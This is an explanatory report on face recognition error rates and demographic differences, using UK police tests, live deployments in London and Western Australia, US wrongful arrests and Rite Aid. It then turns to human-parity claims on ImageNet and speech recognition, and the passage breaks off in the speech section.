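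Some of the difference may come from the data. Pictures from different countries may be taken with different cameras and lighting, and a photograph filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told FAS that the company finds a ratio of about 1.5 between racial groups in practice. The figure is unpublished and Klare has a commercial interest, but it is so far below 23 that a public test on operational data would be valuable.

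NIST also measures false alarms in database searches. In one of its examples, searches for East Asian women who are not in the database raise about 200 times as many false alarms as searches for European women. In another example, the figure for West African women is about 19 times. These ratios depend partly on group size, because a larger group offers more chances of a false match, and the database contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If most false matches fall within the same group and the algorithm works by one-to-one comparisons, correcting for group size gives much closer ratios of about 60 and 50. NIST's examples also include an algorithm whose false alarm rates were never more than three times the rate for East European women.

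### The algorithm behind the UK police database

Police in the UK run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million pictures of people in custody. On 4 December 2025, the government published a test of the algorithm police used for these searches, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, carried out the test for the Home Office, the interior ministry, and describes it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

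The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. It added pictures of them to a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. Without a threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. That figure alone would make the system look nearly perfect for everybody.

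The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery. The table shows the share of these searches that raised a false alarm at each threshold, and the overall share of searches that found a person who was in the gallery.

| Threshold | Right person found | False alarms, white people | False alarms, Asian people | False alarms, Black people | False alarms, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
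| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The ratio rises with the threshold, much as the bell curves predict. Black people's false alarm rate is about four times that of white people at a threshold of 0.70, ten times at 0.75 and nearly 140 times at 0.80, while the gap shrinks from 39 percentage points to 5. The last ratio is very imprecise, because the 0.04% rate for white people probably comes from a single search. Even so, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 tests.

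At a threshold of 0.90 the false alarms disappear, but the algorithm misses 13% of the Black people who are in the gallery, compared with 9% of the white people and 2% of the Asian people. No threshold in the table gives both high accuracy and equal treatment.

#### Which threshold the police used

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to disclose the threshold in use, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that at the police's setting the algorithm finds a person who is in the gallery in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, the algorithm reaches that rate at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, but not at 0.85, so the police were probably working in the range where the differences between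 groups are large. The Home Office described these differences as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs had learned of the problem in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The chiefs reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained that the system was producing fewer leads. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches would have been correct and others false, but nobody has published the proportions. In the laboratory's test with volunteers, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lost only a few correct matches, but the volunteers' pictures were much better than typical stills from security cameras.

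The test's gallery also differs in make-up from a real one. The people at risk from a false match are those whose custody pictures are in the database, since they may become suspects. White women outnumber Black women by about 13 to one in the arrest figures that the laboratory quotes, so a real gallery gives a white woman's picture many more chances of a false match than the test's balanced gallery did, which would narrow the ratio. But the real database is also about 100 times as big, which would tend to raise false alarms for every group.

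#### The response

The Home Office announced that it had bought a new algorithm and planned to test it in operation early in 2026. The police reissued their guidance, which requires a trained user and an investigating officer to check every potential match by eye. The government also asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter and expected the inspection to begin before the end of March 2026.

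In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Two elected police commissioners concluded, in a statement from their association, the APCC, that the technology had gone into use "without adequate safeguards in place".

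The laboratory tested the algorithm without the safeguard of human review, so its results do not show how many false matches reviewers catch, or whether they catch them as often for Black women as for white men.

### Newer algorithms in the UK tests

The police database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, released in 2020, although the company had since reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

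The replacement comes from Idemia, one of the companies whose search algorithms had shown no detectable differences in 2019. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test with the same volunteers. The algorithm found everyone who was in the gallery and raised no false alarms across a wide range of thresholds, from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's scale.

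Even at a threshold below that range, loose enough to produce false alarms in 5% of searches, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference by race or sex, only by age. Cognitec's algorithm had shown large differences by race at a lower overall false alarm rate of 2.7%, so a stricter threshold does not fully explain the new algorithm's advantage. At a very strict setting, however, it too missed more Black people than white or Asian people.

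The perfect score comes from a test that included only 60 Black women. Even if none of them triggers a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as one in 20, by the rule of three. The volunteers' pictures were also mostly clear, so the test shows little about how the algorithm handles blurred ones.

Police use live face recognition to compare passers-by with a watch list. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports tests of one such system on video of volunteers walking through London crowds. At a threshold of 55, which some police operations have used, and with a watch list of 18,000, the system recognised 89% of the people on the list and raised a false alarm for about one in 5,700 people who were not on it. Differences between groups were not statistically significant at a threshold of 55 or 63.

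At a threshold of 50, the laboratory judged the system not equitable. False alarm rates differed significantly between groups, and the rate for the worst-affected group exceeded the limit of one per 1,000 people suggested in national police guidance. The official summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, lists all three thresholds but gives findings only for the two at which the system passed.

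The laboratory counts a system as equitable if it finds no statistically significant differences. This has the same weakness as the Microsoft group's definition of parity in translation, since a smaller test is easier to pass. At a threshold of 55, even with a watch list of 180,000, only three volunteers triggered false alarms: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. Three cases are too few to show whether there is a difference. Canmetin and colleagues add that the laboratory's data include too few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody younger, although NIST found more false matches among children.

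### Whether the gap is closing

Optimists mostly cite absolute error rates. The Security Industry Association, the industry's trade body, argued in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that the large ratios in NIST's 2019 study concealed small error rates. Only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group on mugshots. ITIF, a think tank, made a similar argument about missed matches in *The Critics Were Wrong*, noting that five of the 17 most accurate verification algorithms missed fewer than 1% of pairs of photos of the same person in every group.

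These figures are more reassuring for unlocking a phone than for searching a database. By the gallery formula, a false match rate of 1% produces a false alarm in practically every search of a database of 1,000 people. FAS reports some evidence that differences between groups grow as the task gets harder.

FAS distinguishes absolute from relative differences. If a new version cuts the error rate from 4% to 2% for women and from 2% to 1% for men, the gap shrinks from two percentage points to one, but the rate for women is still twice the rate for men. The absolute gap has clearly shrunk since 2018, while the relative gap has followed no consistent trend. FAS compared successive versions of leading algorithms in NIST's tests from 2018 to 2026 and found that some developers had greatly reduced the differences, while others had made no progress or had let them grow.

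Idemia's results show that an algorithm can be highly accurate on clear pictures, with little difference between groups. But the police database shows that a national service can keep using a five-year-old algorithm at a loose threshold long after better ones are on the market. To know which case applies to it, an agency has to measure both error rates for each group, with the software version and threshold it uses, rather than rely on the industry's progress or an overall accuracy score.

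## Police and shop deployments, 2016 to 2026

An agency cannot work out how often its alerts will be right from its two error rates alone, even if it has measured both at its own threshold. It also needs to know what share of the people passing the camera are on the watch list, and on a busy street that share is very small.

### Fifty thousand passers-by

Suppose 50,000 people walk past a police camera and five of them are on the watch list. The system raises an alert for 80% of the people on the list and, wrongly, for 0.1% of everyone else. The expected numbers are

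true alerts = 5 × 0.8 = 4

false alerts = 49,995 × 0.001 ≈ 50

Only 4 of the 54 alerts, or 7%, point to a wanted person, although the system gives the right result for 99.9% of passers-by. About 10,000 unlisted people pass for every listed one, so even a 0.1% error rate among them produces more false alerts than correct ones. That rate is realistic. It was the target for a Home Office trial at the port of Holyhead in November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*.

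If p is the share of passers-by on the list, d the detection rate and f the false alert rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

This problem doesn't show up on LFW because half its pairs show the same person. If p were one half and the two error rates stayed the same, 99.9% of the system's matches would be correct, compared with 7% on the street.

The table keeps the five wanted people and the 80% detection rate, and changes only the false alert rate.

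| False alert rate | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 4 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 4 | 89% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 0.17 | 4 | 96% |

Better detection would hardly help, because a system that found all five wanted people at the original false alert rate would still be right in only 5 of 55 alerts. Choosing a place where wanted people are more common helps much more. With 50 of them in the crowd, the share of correct alerts rises from 7% to 44%. A longer watch list also puts more wanted people in the crowd, but it usually raises the false alert rate too.

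### London's first trials

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, tested live face recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Two University of Essex researchers, Fussey and Murray, watched the last six tests from the control rooms and on the street. They followed 42 alerts from the camera to the outcome in their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019).

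Officers in the control room compared each camera picture with the watch-list picture. They rejected 16 alerts and tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26. Four disappeared into the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that 14 had been matched incorrectly and eight correctly.

Fussey and Murray call these eight matches "verifiably" correct because nobody checked the 20 people officers let go or lost. The share of false alerts is therefore between 14 in 42 (33%) and 34 in 42 (81%). It is probably close to the upper figure, since some of the alerts officers rejected had matched people of different sexes or ethnic groups.

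A correct match was not always useful. In Romford, the system recognised a man who was still on an out-of-date watch list although the courts had already dealt with his case. He set off a second alert when he walked past again about an hour later.

A loose threshold probably caused most of the false alerts. The police used the manufacturer's recommended setting of 0.55, and Fussey and Murray list the similarity scores for 37 of the 42 alerts. Of the seven that scored 0.61 or higher, six were confirmed as correct, and officers rejected the other without a check. Of the 30 that scored lower, identity checks confirmed two as correct and nine as wrong. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine mistaken stops but also lost two correct matches. Because that threshold is picked after the event, it looks better than it would have in advance.

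### Four error rates for one trial

The public heard very different error rates for these trials. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reported that the system was 81% inaccurate and that the Met had attacked the findings. Biometric Update's *Stakeholders split on London police use of public facial recognition* gave the Met's own figure as about one error in 1,000. The rates differed because each side divided the number of false alerts by a different total.

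| What counts as an error | Divided by | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | Faces scanned | About 0.1% |
| Alerts that officers rejected | Alerts | 38% (16 of 42) |
| Stops of the wrong person | People stopped and checked | 64% (14 of 22) |
| Alerts not confirmed as correct | Alerts | 81% (34 of 42) |

Passers-by can use the error rate per face scanned to judge how likely the system is to flag them by mistake, but an officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the share of alerts that are wrong. An officer who hears that the system is wrong once in 1,000 times, and takes this to mean one alert in 1,000 instead of one face scanned in 1,000, will be far too confident in each alert.

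The 81% figure is also flawed, because it counts every unchecked alert as a mistake. The 38% comes from the method used by reviewers of a similar trial in South Wales. That method counts an alert as false only if the operator rejects it, so the system looks better when operators accept alerts too readily. At the first two trials Fussey and Murray observed, in Stratford, officers accepted all five alerts they could act on. All five were wrong, but the South Wales method would give an error rate of zero.

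The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports that the Met's cameras scanned 8,600 faces at Oxford Circus in February 2020 and raised seven false alerts and one true one. False alerts therefore made up 0.08% of faces scanned and 87.5% of alerts. Scaling the hypothetical case of 50,000 passers-by down to 8,600 gives about nine false alerts and 0.7 true ones, very close to the reported counts.

By May 2023, the group had counted 150 false matches among the Met's 175 matches since 2016, or about 85%. Of the false matches, 95 came from the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, where the police used an older algorithm. The 85% rate is therefore a poor guide to the system they were using by 2023, though it is a fair summary of the whole period.

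### Live use since 2024

Recent official figures show far fewer false alerts. The Met's deployments between September 2024 and September 2025 led to 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the force put its false alert rate at 0.0003% of more than three million faces. That rate amounts to ten false alerts, which would be only about 1% of all alerts even if every correct one had led to an arrest.

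The newest large trial took place in Western Australia between 22 June and 31 October 2026. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports 1,380,882 faces, 292 alerts and 122 arrests. Nine alerts were incorrect, which the police express as a rate of 0.00065% per face. The rate per alert is 3.1%. Both rates are low, so the choice of denominator does not change the conclusion here.

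| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | More than 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Holyhead port, November 2025 | About 7,500 | 0 | 1 |
| Croydon, south London, six-month pilot of fixed cameras | 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| London railway stations, 2026 | More than 500,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | 122 |

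SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports the Croydon arrests, and Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports the single false alert.

The Australian figures also fit the earlier calculation about passers-by. The system raised a false alert for about one face in 153,000 and produced 283 correct alerts, or one for every 4,900 faces. Wanted people were at least twice as common as in the invented case, and false alerts were about 150 times rarer. "Wanted" is a loose term here because the list of about 4,000 people (Biometric Update, *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*) covered more than fugitives. Half of all alerts, 146, identified registered sex offenders, whom officers then spoke to.

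The trial at London's railway stations had one of the lowest false alert rates in the table but the worst results. A low false alert rate is of little use to the police if the system does not find anyone they want. By June 2026 the cameras had scanned more than 330,000 faces and raised one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, puts the final count at more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition, at a cost of £320,000.

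The Met's false alert rate has fallen since 2019 from about one face in 1,000 to one in 300,000. Newer software and stricter thresholds each explain part of the drop. The force's statement *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives the usual threshold as 0.64 and the minimum as 0.6, compared with 0.55 in the early trials, although scores from different versions of an algorithm may not be on the same scale. The statement also reports 12 false alerts in a year, none of which led to an arrest.

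Eight of the ten false alerts in the annual report involved Black people. The Met called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 18 times, compared with about once in 2,400 if a quarter were.

### From a security camera to a cell

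The best-documented harm in the United States comes from database searches for an unknown suspect, usually someone filmed by a security camera. The person investigators identify is not present during the search, so they cannot clear up a mistake on the spot.

In 2020, such a search wrongly matched Robert Williams, a Black man from Detroit, to a surveillance picture of a thief. FAS prints that picture beside the photograph of Williams that the software matched to it, and observes that a person would struggle to say whether the two show the same man. Human review could therefore add very little, because the reviewer had the same poor picture as the software. The police should then have looked for other kinds of evidence, such as proof that Williams had been near the scene, but they arrested him on the basis of the image and handcuffed him in front of his daughters. Canmetin and colleagues recount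 that the police later blamed the mistake on the quality of the picture.

In 2025 a face recognition result connected Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, with a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Her resemblance to the suspect was not evidence that she had made the journey. Investigators could have looked for a ticket, a phone record or a payment along the way before asking for an arrest. Officers arrested her while she was looking after four children, and she spent nearly six months in jail. According to FAS, she could not pay her bills while in jail and lost her home. Lipps is white, unlike most of the known victims.

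Other investigations failed at the same points. The image that led police to Christopher Gatlin was grainy and showed a hooded, partly hidden face, according to FAS. Police had no corroborating evidence, but Gatlin spent 17 months in custody for an assault he had not committed. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. Richard Dillon told officers in Florida that he had been more than 300 miles from the crime. Their key evidence against his alibi was the software's match, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

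#### How many cases there are

FAS counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. In June, CBS News reported "over a dozen". The totals are compatible because the FAS figure is a minimum. The criteria also differ slightly, as FAS counts arrests tied to a misidentification and CBS News counts wrongful arrests linked to the technology. The number can also grow without new mistakes, because old cases keep surfacing. For example, police arrested Dillon in 2023, and he joined a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union in June 2026. About a dozen is a reasonable estimate of the cases known by mid-2026, but there is no official register.

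These figures can't reliably show what share of arrests involving face recognition are wrongful. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests with its help in the first five years, according to FAS, compared with a dozen known wrongful arrests nationwide. But the first number comes from police records, while the second counts only people who managed to prove their innocence and interest a lawyer or reporter.

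### Rite Aid

Shops also use watch lists, but with less training than the police and no investigators. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid ran face recognition in its stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to FAS, alerts based on bad matches led staff to confront customers, order some of them out and, on one occasion, search an 11-year-old girl.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, later banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. It found that false positives were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and that Rite Aid had switched on the system without proper safeguards. FAS adds that the company used low-quality pictures, trained its employees badly and placed the system mostly in non-white neighbourhoods.

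These faults made each other worse, because Rite Aid used poor pictures, which raise the false match rate, and concentrated its cameras where that rate was already higher. Nearly every pharmacy customer is there to shop, so false alerts could easily outnumber true ones, as in the example of the 50,000 passers-by, and a store manager could not have learned this from any benchmark score for the algorithm.

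### Errors of the algorithm and errors of the system

An algorithm can make a false match or miss a true one. The whole system, which includes the watch list, the camera, the staff and the rules, makes an error when it leads to the wrong treatment of a person. Either kind of error can happen without the other. In Romford, the algorithm correctly recognised the man whose case was closed, but officers stopped him because of an old record. In Soho, the algorithm confused a man with a woman, but officers rejected the alert and nobody was harmed.

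#### A list that is never empty

The distinction is hardest to draw in searches without a threshold, which return a ranked list of similar faces even if the culprit was never enrolled. Everybody on the list is then innocent, but the algorithm has worked as designed. The error begins when somebody assumes that the most similar face in the database belongs to the person in the picture.

During London's live trials, the control room saw only alerts above the threshold of 0.55, but the handheld devices of officers on the street had no threshold. According to Fussey and Murray, the devices showed a ranked list of possible matches that included faces scoring below 0.55. These officers were therefore using a different system from the one the police had tested.

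#### Lookalikes in a large database

A resemblance is also weaker evidence when it comes from searching a large database. Suppose a careful reviewer would mistake one stranger in 100,000 for the suspect. If a tip-off leads the police to one man and he looks like the person in the picture, coincidence is unlikely. But if they search ten million photographs, the database will contain about 100 innocent people whom the reviewer would accept as a match, and the software is designed to put those people at the top of its results.

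A reviewer who confirms the resemblance does not add independent evidence, because the search selected the candidate for that resemblance. The same is true of a witness who picks the candidate out of a set of photographs. FAS reports that in some cases police made this worse by using suggestive remarks to prompt witnesses to confirm the software's choice. Evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as a fingerprint or a phone's location, does not have this weakness.

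#### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Police forces rely on human review to catch the algorithm's mistakes. Fussey and Murray observed this review at six trials, and officers did not overrule any alert until about halfway through the third. At one briefing, an officer told the team that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded". When the people in the control van disagreed about an alert, the practice at one trial was to intervene. Sometimes they radioed a description to officers on the street before they had decided, and each time the officers tried to stop the person. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene".

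Officers also had little time to review matches carefully. In Stratford they stood so close to the cameras that a matched person reached them within seconds. Moving them further away gave control room staff more time to judge the match, but the officers then lost people in the crowd. At one Soho trial, the radio and tablets failed, so the officer who had been judging the match ran out after the person himself. It was the wrong person, and a calmer look at the pictures afterwards revealed important differences.

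The officers did not always defer to the system. They became more sceptical with practice and rejected six of the nine alerts on the second day in Soho. Their judgement also improved the results. At least 36% of the people they stopped and checked were correctly identified, whereas only 19% of all alerts were confirmed as correct. But scepticism can also lead officers to dismiss correct matches. On two occasions, an officer on the street stopped someone whose match colleagues in the van had rejected or were about to reject, and the match was correct. On three others, street officers overrode a rejection and stopped the wrong person.

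This agrees with the experiments by Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, in which people accepted some of a machine's wrong answers and overruled some of its right ones. According to FAS, human review is also unlikely to help much because the software is often more accurate than the reviewer and tends to fail on the pairs that people also find hard.

### The reply that procedure is at fault

Police forces and the industry respond that the technology works when people follow the rules. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames the failures there on police who treated candidates from a search as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, rather than as leads to investigate independently. Under Western Australian police rules, an alert alone is not grounds for an arrest, and the Met says that trained officers review every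 alert before anyone acts on it.

The American cases support much of this. A rule against arrests based on a face match alone would probably have protected Gatlin, and comparing Woodruff with the full surveillance footage should have cleared her. Police could have checked Dillon's alibi and Lipps's whereabouts. They did not need a better algorithm to avoid any of these mistakes. The Met's recent record also supports this, since none of its 12 false alerts led to an arrest. A person stopped on the street can usually prove their identity within minutes, before any arrest.

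The reply is weaker where the procedure itself depends on the face. Williams's picture was too poor for a person to correct the software, so requiring human review would have achieved nothing. Only a rule against searching with such pictures, or one requiring other evidence, could have helped. In London's early trials, officers were told never to treat an alert as sufficient on its own, and they followed up with identity checks as planned. They still stopped 14 wrong people, because checking someone's identity means stopping them, which is already an intrusion. The Met's count of arrests leaves out experiences like that of Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime mentioned by Canmetin and colleagues. Live face recognition misidentified him in London in 2024, and he described the stop that followed as aggressive.

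At Rite Aid, procedure and technology are hard to separate. Better training would have helped the staff, but the higher false positive rate in some neighbourhoods came from how the algorithm performed on those customers and pictures. FAS concludes that the harm comes from both, and that rules for use can be fixed faster than the technology.

If officers in several places misuse a system in the same way and with similar results, a buyer should expect the misuse to recur and count it as part of the system's performance, not as an exception. The briefing in London suggests that confident claims about accuracy make such misuse more likely. An agency that wants credit for its safeguards would need to show how often they work by reporting the numbers of searches, candidates that reviewers rejected, and arrests in which other evidence existed beforehand.

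### What the records leave out

Hardly any of the published figures cover missed matches, because police have no way to count the wanted people who walk past a camera without triggering an alert. Neither the Western Australian results nor the Met's tally of false alerts includes a figure for them. Any force can reduce its false alerts almost to zero by raising the threshold, and its statistics will not show the additional matches it misses as a result.

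In tests with volunteers, the National Physical Laboratory found that the Met's system recognised 89% of the people on a watch list at a threshold of 0.6 and gave a false alert for 0.017% of the others, according to Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met*. The system therefore missed about one listed person in nine. At the Met's usual setting of 0.64, the share missed should be at least as high, unless the software has improved.

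Police can measure how often a live system misses people on its watch list. In the early London trials, the Met kept a second watch list of its own officers and technical staff, who walked past the cameras to test the system. Without a check like this, there is no way to tell whether the system at the railway stations produced no correct alerts because nobody on the list passed through or because it missed the people who did.

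False alerts may also go unrecorded. In London, Big Brother Watch's observers saw people trigger alerts without being stopped by officers, and found that the police had sometimes logged these alerts as true matches without any further check. The Met's live false alert rate is about 50 times lower than the laboratory rate at a threshold of 0.6. The Met's stricter threshold and different watch lists could explain the gap, but so could counting unchecked alerts as true matches, and outsiders do not have the data to tell.

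The gap is even wider for searches of stored photographs. An innocent person whom the police question and release may never learn that their name came from face recognition software, and a defendant who accepts a plea bargain has little chance to find out. The known wrongful arrests are those in which the victim discovered the search, proved the error and made it public.

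## Parity claims in image classification, speech, translation and medicine, 2015 to 2020

Outsiders can rarely check how well a face recognition system works when police use it. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers claimed that software performed as well as people in four other fields. Three of the claims came from Microsoft and one from Google. These claims were easier to check because the test material was public or the developer studied its own product in use.

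### One annotator on ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010, its organisers ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories, including about 120 breeds of dog. Each photograph had one official label, and a program made an error if none of its five guesses matched that label. In February 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reported an error rate of 4.94% and said this was the first result to beat the human rate of 5.1%.

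The 5.1% human error rate came from one annotator. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the contest, describes how this person practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, using a list with 13 example pictures beside each category. About a quarter of the errors occurred because the annotator did not realise the right category was on the list, and another 37% came from confusing similar species or breeds.

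A second annotator practised on only 100 images and got 12.0% of 258 test images wrong. The winning program of 2013 had an error rate of 11.7%, so it would already have counted as superhuman if the organisers had used this annotator's score as the human baseline.

The 2015 margin, 4.94% against 5.1%, was also tiny. It equals two or three of the annotator's 1,500 images, and the 95% confidence interval for the annotator's error rate runs from about 4.0% to 6.3%. Kaiming He and colleagues combined six networks to reach 4.94%, and their best single network did worse than the annotator, with an error rate of 5.71%. Only the machine's score benefited from averaging in this comparison, whereas the human score on LFW had come from a panel of ten.

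Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects. Later accounts tend to omit such details. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives the baseline as the error rate of "a trained human" and credits a later network, ResNet, with beating it first.

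### The same people on old and new images

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and had crowd workers check them under the original instructions. Every network did worse on the new images. The best one's accuracy fell from 83% to 72% with one guess, and from 96% to 90% with five. The five-guess drop was equal to about five years of progress in the ImageNet contest.

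People might also find the new images harder, so a fall in machine scores does not settle a parity claim. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020) by having five people each label 1,000 old and 1,000 new images in random order. The team also changed the scoring to accept any label that its reviewers had judged correct, because many photographs show several objects from the list.

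| Who or what labelled the images | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a widely used network | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Best network | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

The best network outscored two of the five people on the original images and none of them on the new ones. No person's score changed by more than a point, while the networks lost between 5 and 8 points. The difference between people and networks was larger for objects than for animals. On objects, the best person got more than 99% right on both sets, while the best network got 95% right on the original images and 89% on the new ones.

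These five people helped write the study. They had practised on 3,000 images and produced a 400-page guide to the categories. Three had reviewed the test images long before, although the other two did just as well. All five also helped decide which labels counted as correct, which may have favoured answers like their own. The study therefore shows what well-prepared people can do. By that standard the 2015 claim was wrong, since all five were more accurate than the networks of early 2015, by 3% to 9%.

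Researchers disagree about how much of the networks' drop in accuracy was a real failure. The 2019 team had matched the new images to the old ones in difficulty by using the share of crowd workers who accepted each label. With few workers per image, this share is noisy, so some images look easier than they are. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues corrected for the noise in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) and estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes much of the drop to a larger share of images with several valid labels in the new set than in the old one.

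Both corrections make the networks look less fragile, but neither shows them to be as robust as people. Shankar and colleagues had already allowed for several valid labels, and the networks still lost at least 5 points. Any slight extra difficulty in the new images hardly affected practised people.

### Rankings that survived

The new test set also produced the best evidence that progress on ImageNet was real. Recht and colleagues found that the networks ranked in almost exactly the same order on both sets, and each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one. Many researchers had suspected that developers, who had used the same test images for almost a decade, had fitted their networks to those particular pictures. If they had, the newest networks should have gained little on the new images.

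*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) confirmed this with 78 standard networks, whose old scores predicted their new scores almost perfectly. The networks' ranking also held on image collections that differ more from the original. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained six well-known network designs on one such collection, ImageNot, and saw gains similar to those on ImageNet.

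A benchmark can thus show which of two networks is better but be a poor guide to how accurate either will be, and a parity claim depends on that accuracy. When accuracy falls together for all the networks but not for people, the networks keep their order but do worse relative to people, as the best network in the table did.

The rankings also have limits. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested networks with ImageNet scores from 57% to 83% on six practical tasks, such as classifying pictures from wildlife cameras and satellites. On several of these tasks, networks with higher ImageNet scores did not consistently do better. *Are we done with ImageNet?* collected new labels for the existing ImageNet images and found that recent gains were substantially smaller under those labels.

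The labels remain a problem in 2026. The contest organisers had judged about five of the annotator's 1,500 images, or 0.3%, to be mislabelled. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues used revised category definitions to relabel all 50,000 images in the validation set, a separate part of the collection. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from the list of categories.

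The most accurate network in their comparison scored 91.4% on the corrected labels. Their figures imply that it also repeated the original wrong label on at least a third of the mislabelled images that show something from the list. It had probably learned the labellers' habits from training images labelled in the same way, which raises a benchmark score without making the answers more correct.

Image classifiers in 2026 name species and breeds far better than untrained people do, and are good enough to correct trained annotators. In an earlier case study that Volkov and colleagues cite, annotators re-examined difficult images for which the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o differed from theirs, and adopted the model's answer about half the time.

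### Telephone conversations

Speech researchers measure mistakes by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. For years they quoted a human rate of 4% on recorded telephone conversations. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) traced that figure only as far as a reference to a "personal communication".

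The Microsoft team therefore measured the human error rate itself. Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial transcription firm every week, where one person typed a transcript and another corrected it. One week the team included a standard test among the recordings without saying so. One part of the test, Switchboard, consists of strangers discussing a set topic, and the other, CallHome, consists of friends and relatives chatting. Microsoft's system made slightly fewer errors than the transcribers on both.

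Researchers at IBM, a competitor, doubted the human figures and commissioned their own. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), three transcribers chosen for the quality of their past work transcribed the same recordings. They listened to the audio three or four times, and a senior colleague then checked each transcript.

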